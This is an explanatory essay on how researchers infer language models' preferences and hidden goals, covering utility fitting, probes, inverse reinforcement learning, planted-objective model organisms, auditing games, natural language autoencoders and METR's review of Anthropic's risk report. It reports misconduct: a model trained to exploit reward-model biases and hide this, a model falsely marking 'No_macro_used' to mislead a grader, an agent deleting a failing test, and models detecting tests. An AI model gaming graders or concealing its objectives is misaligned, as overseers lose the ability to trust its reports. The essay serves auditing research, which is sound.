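The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They then showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers can vary, they repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

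To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If a third outcome z has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, x should beat z with probability Φ(1.8), or about 0.96. The Thurstonian model predicts this even if nobody has asked about x and z together, so researchers can test the fit on pairs they held out.

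Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as language models became larger. The largest models also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected if a fair coin decided each pair.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the basic result with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

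### What a consistent ranking shows

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". A utility function's close fit to a model's choices is good evidence that the model ranks outcomes on something like a single scale, but it doesn't show what the scale measures. A program that always chose the option with the longer description would never make cyclic choices, and a utility function would fit its choices almost perfectly.

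Some of their other tests exclude rules that crude. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models also valued intermediate states roughly in line with the value of the outcomes they were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

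A serious rival explanation is that the language model answers these questions by judging which outcome a sensible person would call better, without that judgement affecting anything else it does. Such a model would also rank outcomes consistently, value gambles sensibly and name a famous painting. The results of each test are therefore probably about as likely under this explanation as under one in which the model pursues the outcomes (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

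### What probes and steering add

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. The activations therefore contain the information needed to rank the outcomes. But activations contain a lot of information about any text the model reads, and a probe can't show which of it the model uses to choose, so finding out requires an intervention.

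In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic left out of training. The probe did better than one trained on a separate program's encoding of the text, so it was probably detecting more than the subject of each task.

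They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on one task and subtracted it on the other. As they went from subtracting a large amount on a task to adding a large amount, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much better evidence for the second claim than a probe's accuracy is, although it doesn't establish how much Gemma relies on this direction when its activations aren't altered.

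The values that the direction represents seem to change with the character Gemma is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That correlation is weak, but we would expect a negative one if the probe had only learned the assistant's preferences. The direction may represent something like "favoured by the character I am playing", in which case a claim about Gemma's goals also has to specify the character.

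### When the question or its setting changes

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* were exchange rates. GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, a single life in one equals exp(Δb/a) lives in the other, where Δb is the difference between their values of b. If, for illustration, a = 0.5 and Δb = 1.15, the exchange rate is about 10. Halving Δb reduces it to about 3.2, although the ranking of the two countries stays the same. A modest change in the utilities can therefore change the exchange rate a great deal.

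*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's preference between countries depended on having to choose. GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. Without the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

This makes the ten-to-one rate hard to take literally, because forced choices can reveal a consistent lean without showing that the chooser would give up anything for it. Someone who usually calls "heads" when forced to choose may not pay a penny to get heads. The ranking could still be meaningful, since GPT-4o's developers probably trained it to give egalitarian answers to sensitive questions, and "no preference" may itself be a learned response.

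Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When models were unsure, they often chose the same letter in both orders of the options, which Mazeika and colleagues treated as indifference. Averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. It removes a preference for a letter but not a slight, consistent lean towards a country.

They had also checked that utilities stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and the addition of unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that such changes are too superficial a test. They gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The ratios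 between utilities were less stable: for the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

Some of the changes affect conclusions about safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the setting changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects.

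A single utility function is thus a fair summary of which broad kinds of outcome a model ranks higher, but a poor guide to close comparisons in a new setting, even if the model's choices are consistent within one setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investments rarely produced cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but that avoiding cycles didn't mean that they ignored economically irrelevant features of the question.

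### From stated choices to work and games

If a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly, it should do more to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of language models then compared the work done for a top-third outcome with the work done for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing the promised outcomes.

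| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for greater effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. The results with the plea for effort show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. The results with harmful outcomes show that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund, although training to avoid harmful requests could explain this even if the models didn't weigh outcomes.

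This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives. It is weaker evidence that the models have no such motives, because a model that recognized the sponsor as fictional would have no reason to work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The utilities may therefore predict choices better than they predict effort.

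Other experiments attach real consequences to the choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models shared some preferences, such as for technical work over real estate and for well-written prompts, and more capable models chose more consistently. The training objectives did not explain many of the preferences, including one for leisure. If that is right, a goal that training never rewarded can still predict a model's choices.

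*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions predicted how the same models played games. The test used only the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for, but predictions and play still differed. They differed most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself. Differences in the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment depended on the game and the model.

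Using only the last round was sensible, because a player who gives money away in earlier rounds might be generous, or might be selfish and expect a favour in return.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method of looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to get a high score.

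To do this, researchers have to assume something about how the system turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is short because one can define a planner that produces π no matter what the reward is.

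Suppose a robot can turn towards its dock or towards the stairs, and always turns towards the dock:

| Planner | Reward for dock | Reward for stairs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Dock |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dock |
| Turns towards the dock regardless | 0 | 0 | Dock |

The first robot has the goal of reaching the dock and is good at achieving it. The second has the goal of avoiding the dock but always chooses the worst actions for doing so, and the third has no goal.

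Moving the dock could expose a robot that was really steering towards warmth, but it can't separate the first two robots. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

in every situation, so no observation of behaviour can favour one over the other, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This makes the problem worse than the better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as doubling every reward, and observers can resolve others by watching the system in enough different environments.

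The Thurstonian model also assumes that a language model usually names the outcome it prefers. A language model with the opposite preferences that always named the outcome it liked less would produce the same data, and every fitted utility would have the wrong sign.

### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

It is tempting to dismiss the perverse robot as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps:

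1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run them to get the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A planner that follows the policy regardless of reward, paired with a reward of zero, is hardly longer than the policy. It is therefore among the simplest pairs.
3. Reversing the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. So the perverse pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

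They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the degenerate pair in the second step, because it has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. This part is a conjecture, and it may not hold for a chess program, whose shortest description could well be a search procedure and a way of scoring positions. The third step still applies to the chess program.

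The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that operations such as reversing a sign be short to write, which seems fair.

Complete reversal may look like only a difference in labels, since engineers already treat minimizing a function and maximizing its negative as the same thing. The ambiguity matters more in practice when a planner makes only some mistakes. For example, an AI agent that deletes a failing test from a piece of software may care more about a clean report than about working code, or it may care about the code and wrongly believe that the test is obsolete. These two explanations call for different remedies. Psychologists had the same difficulty with the two-stage task, where planners with a wrong model of the task seemed to act partly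 out of habit.

### Recovering a reward used in training

With a language model, researchers can sometimes check the inferred reward against the one used in training. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, and then tried to recover that reward.

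To infer the reward from the outputs, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before that training. They then fitted a linear score on a language model's activations to rank the non-toxic output in each pair higher. If x is the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic output's score, the loss was −x when x was positive and −2x when it was negative, so a pair in the wrong order raised the loss twice as much as a pair in the right order with the same gap lowered it.

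The recovered scores classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the true reward. New models trained with the recovered scores were also about as good at avoiding toxic language, or better.

These results show that the recovered reward is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is the reward used in training. The researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so an ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same pairs might have done as well. The recovered reward was also more accurate than the true reward, whereas a faithful copy would make the same mistakes. A better test would check whether the two rewards misjudge the same sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues report that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

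Even a perfect recovery would support only the third claim about goals. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a language model's own values with the reward model used to train it, and the robot that learned to seek warmth shows that the two can differ.

### What can narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that the system usually chooses well and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This excludes both the perverse robot and the robot with no goals. It can also mislead, because if a system repeats the same mistake, the result will look like its goal.

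A weaker assumption is that a system responds sensibly to information. If the agent that deleted the test restores it after learning that the test is valid, a mistaken belief better explains the deletion. If it deletes the test again, a preference for clean reports becomes more likely. These observations would not reveal the perverse planner with the reversed reward, but few investigators need to take that possibility seriously.

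Knowing how developers trained a model suggests which goals to test, but it can't show which of them the model acquired. Training that scores only outputs gives the first two robots identical scores, and it would have given the robot that seeks warmth full marks as long as the dock was in the warm corner. The list of goals to test may also be incomplete, if Wang and colleagues are right that many preferences don't come from the training objectives. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by planting a goal in a model themselves, so that they know at least one correct answer in advance.

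Access to a model's internal states helps most, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies only to an observer who sees nothing but behaviour. An engineer who could open the robot might find the number it computes for each direction, raise the number for the stairs, and see which way the robot turned. The first robot would turn towards the stairs, and the second would turn away even more firmly. Gilg and colleagues did something similar when they raised the score of one task and Gemma chose it. Their experiment shows which way the score influences the choice, but it doesn't separate how much Gemma values a task from what Gemma expects the task to involve. An investigator would need to change the two independently to tell a bad goal from a mistaken belief.

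## Looking for a planted objective inside a language model

Researchers call a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, if they have trained it to have a known trait. If they plant a goal in one and ask other people to find it, they can score the investigators' answers, which nobody can do with an ordinary language model.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model organism that several later studies have reused. Its objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF by exploiting mistakes in how they grade outputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of its training:

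1. The model trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

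Marks and colleagues left the other five preferences out of the second stage to find out what the model had learned. If it had learned to do whatever reward models like, it should act on those five too, but if it had only picked up 47 separate habits, it would have no reason to.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They scored sample answers by how many of the applicable preferences each followed, then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. The model also began to follow the five held-out preferences more often. Training only on high-scoring answers generalized less well.

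### What the auditing teams found

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four auditing teams without telling them its objective. Three of the four identified it, according to a summary by the United Nations University. One useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few features. The auditors looked at which features were active when the model behaved oddly and used them to find the synthetic documents, including in some cases where searching the training data by meaning had failed.

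The auditors could therefore use the training data as well as the model's activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on the data. A later study they describe supports this, since AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own data but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. The sparse autoencoder may thus have worked mainly by helping auditors find incriminating text from the training data, which shows what the model was trained on but not what now drives its behavior.

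Some methods needed only the model's outputs. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message, or give it a passage that describes "the assistant" in the third person and let it finish. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original experiment these methods revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In their own version of the experiment, both methods worked until they trained the model specifically to resist questioning, and then almost always failed.

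Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of the success rate. If we treat the teams as a random sample of all possible auditors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

### Features for reward-model bias

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs, which show how features in a replacement model affect one another, to a similarly trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Lindsey's team found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint and often saw such features at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but didn't find them in later layers.

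That token comes before the first word of the answer, so the feature can't be a reaction to chocolate the model has already put in a recipe. Its position suggests the model had linked reward-model bias to the assistant role, whatever the user asked for.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar feature in their Llama model, using a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activation at the same opening token over many prompts and inspected the top 20. One of these was active on the synthetic documents and also where the model acted on quite different preferences, such as giving a country's population in brackets, recommending films or encouraging people to vote.

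This is some evidence that one internal state links the behaviours. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they picked the feature from a set of 20. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its label is far from obvious. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

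### A goal or a piece of knowledge

Even if suppressing such a feature stopped the odd behaviour, researchers would still have to decide whether the feature was part of a goal or part of knowledge that influences the answers.

Suppose one model aims for a high score and uses the list of preferences to work out which answers will get one. Another has learned from the documents that AI assistants put chocolate in recipes and recommend films, and it does the same because it is playing an AI assistant, not to get a high score.

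| Test | Model that aims for a high score | Model that plays the part |
|---|---|---|
| The five held-out preferences | Acts on them | Acts on them |
| Suppressing the reward-model feature | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| Evidence that reward models now penalize chocolate | Leaves chocolate out | Probably keeps adding it |

The first two tests barely distinguish these rival explanations (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because both models learned about all 52 preferences from the same documents and both use that knowledge. The third test changes the model's beliefs about the reward without changing its usual behaviour. It is still not decisive, because the model might be playing an assistant that does whatever earns a high score. But such a model would also adapt its behaviour to new information about the reward, so whether it has the goal or is playing the part would matter much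 less for predicting what it will do.

### Turning activations into sentences

Features come with no labels, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the concept an auditor needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English instead. It consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study, and works like this:

1. Record the activation h at one layer for one token.
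2. Feed h to the first network, the verbalizer, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, which is at most about 500 tokens long.
3. Give z to the second network, the reconstructor, which has only the original's layers up to the one being studied. It outputs R(z), an estimate of h.
4. Adjust both networks to bring R(z) closer to h.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

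L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean leaves an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

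The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both networks on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which already gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two networks were probably not using a private code.

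The descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and so were statements that recurred over several tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as training continued, even though reconstruction improved.

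Researchers can also use the autoencoder to intervene on the original model. They edit a description, reconstruct one activation from the old description and one from the new, and add the difference to the original model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse and changed the rhymes to match. When the added difference was large enough, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

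Another experiment came closer to testing a goal. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited descriptions of one token in that code, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and steered Opus with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when it was steered with a random direction.

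This resembles the third test in the table, because the edit concerned the reward, not the number to output. But the effect is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

### An AI auditor with a verbalizer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Marks and colleagues' model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model organism's training data, the agent found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

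In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model until it did something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The agent then read descriptions of the model's activations and found one describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't help it find significantly more of them.

The improvement over the other tools is substantial, but several details of the experiment limit what it shows about goals:

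- An audit counted as a success if it established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. That is a finding about knowledge, which a model that only plays the part would also have.
- The verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so its own weights already contained something about the invented Oxford paper. A description that mentions the paper might draw on those weights and not on the activation.
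- The researchers placed the autoencoder at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the reward-model feature. Autoencoders placed two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help with the second problem. If the verbalizer mentioned reward-model biases just as often for that model, the mentions would be weak evidence about the activations.

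A control like this would also measure the false-alarm rate, on which the value of a positive report depends heavily. Suppose the auditor finds the planted motive in 13% of audits of the model that has it, and reports it in 1% of audits of a model that doesn't. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 13. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the ratio would be only 1.3.

A negative report from this auditor is weak evidence that a model has no planted objective. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the report's likelihood ratio is 0.87/0.99, or about 0.88, which lowers the probability of a planted objective from 50% to only 47%. Ten negative reports would lower it to about 22% if the audits were independent, but they wouldn't be, because they would all use the same autoencoder at the same layer.

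### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without explaining what it does. They imagine a description whose first part says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the state, deleting the second doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose changes the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed vector.

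Their other example is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If the reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases have in common, both get the same score, although Šekrst and Geld hold that only the first conveys how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. This slightly overstates what the first phrase conveys, since it mentions Dallas but doesn't say that the model uses Texas to find the capital. Establishing that required the intervention that made the original model answer "Sacramento".

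Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor may be responding to a statement's relevance to the input text rather than its truth, since deleting a false but related statement also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. All the statements in that test were about the input text, so it can't show whether true statements about the model's own processing improve reconstruction.

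The objection seems right about the reconstruction score. If a true and a false account of a state's purpose would allow the activation to be rebuilt equally well, a high FVE is not evidence for one over the other. The objection applies less to the steering experiments, where the original model's behaviour could have contradicted the description. Šekrst and Geld accept that the odd-number result shows a causal link between the state and the choice. But they say the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the steering in the same direction.

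This matters for claims about goals. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a task without macros, but it used one and included a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. They may be right about the grader but wrong about the line's purpose. Reconstruction is a weaker check on the claim about purpose, which is the one someone worried about deception would care about most.

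The same ambiguity affects evidence that a model recognizes when it is being tested, which matters for audits because a model might behave well only in tests. In Opus 4.6, descriptions suggesting such recognition appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards a state associated with being told it was under test, and became rarer or stayed about as common when the researchers made prompts more realistic.

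Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that tracked benchmark formatting or the artificiality of the prompt would produce the same pattern. That explains the comparisons between prompts well but the steering result less well, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a statement about testing, not from a change of format.

### Checking descriptions by other means

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes instead of trusting single claims, and confirming what they suggest with independent methods. In one of its examples from models in which nobody had planted anything, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and those references led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original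 language.

Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound mainly for the behaviors where people need it least. When a model unexpectedly replies in Russian, researchers can check an explanation against the training data. With a hidden objective or strategic deception, they can be certain of the right explanation only if somebody planted the behavior, and production models have no planted behavior to check against.

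That claim is slightly too strong, because an intervention can test a prediction about a production model without anyone knowing its goals in advance. If a model is described as pursuing a high score, researchers can change its information about what scores highly and see whether its behaviour changes to match. But they can't measure how often such descriptions are wrong without models whose goals are already known.

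Šekrst and Geld propose rules that would make the descriptions safer to use. Developers should suppress or steer states to test a sample of the claims about what those states do. They should report these claims separately from the words that identify a state, and mark untested claims as hypotheses. They should also publish the rate of false statements about the input text and treat it as a minimum error rate for statements about the model's processing. The last rule is prudent, but Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the verbalizer's error rates for the two kinds of statement may differ.

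### From a planted goal to one nobody planted

A model organism is itself a surrogate, chosen because its planted problem resembles one that production models might have. Success on it supports a claim about production models only if the methods would work about as well on goals that arose unintentionally.

A planted goal is probably easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training. The synthetic documents describe the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in plain English, so an auditor can search for them and a verbalizer can repeat their wording. A goal that wasn't planted may have no such documents and no convenient name. The auditors in the NLA experiment also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and notes that in practice there may be no specific data responsible for a problem.

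Some differences could make a planted goal harder to find than one that arose by accident. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective. A production model with an accidental goal might have had no such training, and so might reveal the goal when asked directly.

Error rates don't transfer reliably even between two model organisms with the same planted objective. Completing a passage about "the assistant" revealed something in 11.4% of samples from the original model and in almost none from the Llama version. The two have different underlying models and learned concealment in different ways. Neither figure would be a safe estimate for a third model with a different history.

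This uncertainty matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a production model has a harmful hidden goal, and uses an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 75% of such goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it detects 75% of planted goals but only 20% of goals that arose on their own, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. The investigator can't tell which case applies, having measured the detection rate only on planted goals.

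Researchers could narrow the gap by planting goals in more varied ways, without documents that describe them, and by not telling the auditors which layers or data matter. They could also include models with no planted goal, to test whether the auditors report one anyway.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already have to make such judgements about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. According to the report, each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

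The conclusion therefore depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose each would divide the odds of misalignment by three. If all four are independent, odds of 1:1 fall to 1:81. If they share a blind spot, the odds may stay closer to 1:3. The arguments probably overlap somewhat, because a good record with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have detected a problem.

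Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz (2026), in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the review as questioning the method while affirming that risk is low.

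The two judgements are compatible. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of one, whatever its goals are. Capabilities are also easier to test than goals, since a model that completes a task has shown that it can. Failing a task is weaker evidence of inability, because a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic considers strong hidden capabilities unlikely but lists them among the limitations of its argument.

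Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

A judgement that risk is low because the models have limited capabilities needs revisiting whenever the models improve. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so a finding of low risk in a more capable model, using the same methods, would be weak evidence that the risk was still low.
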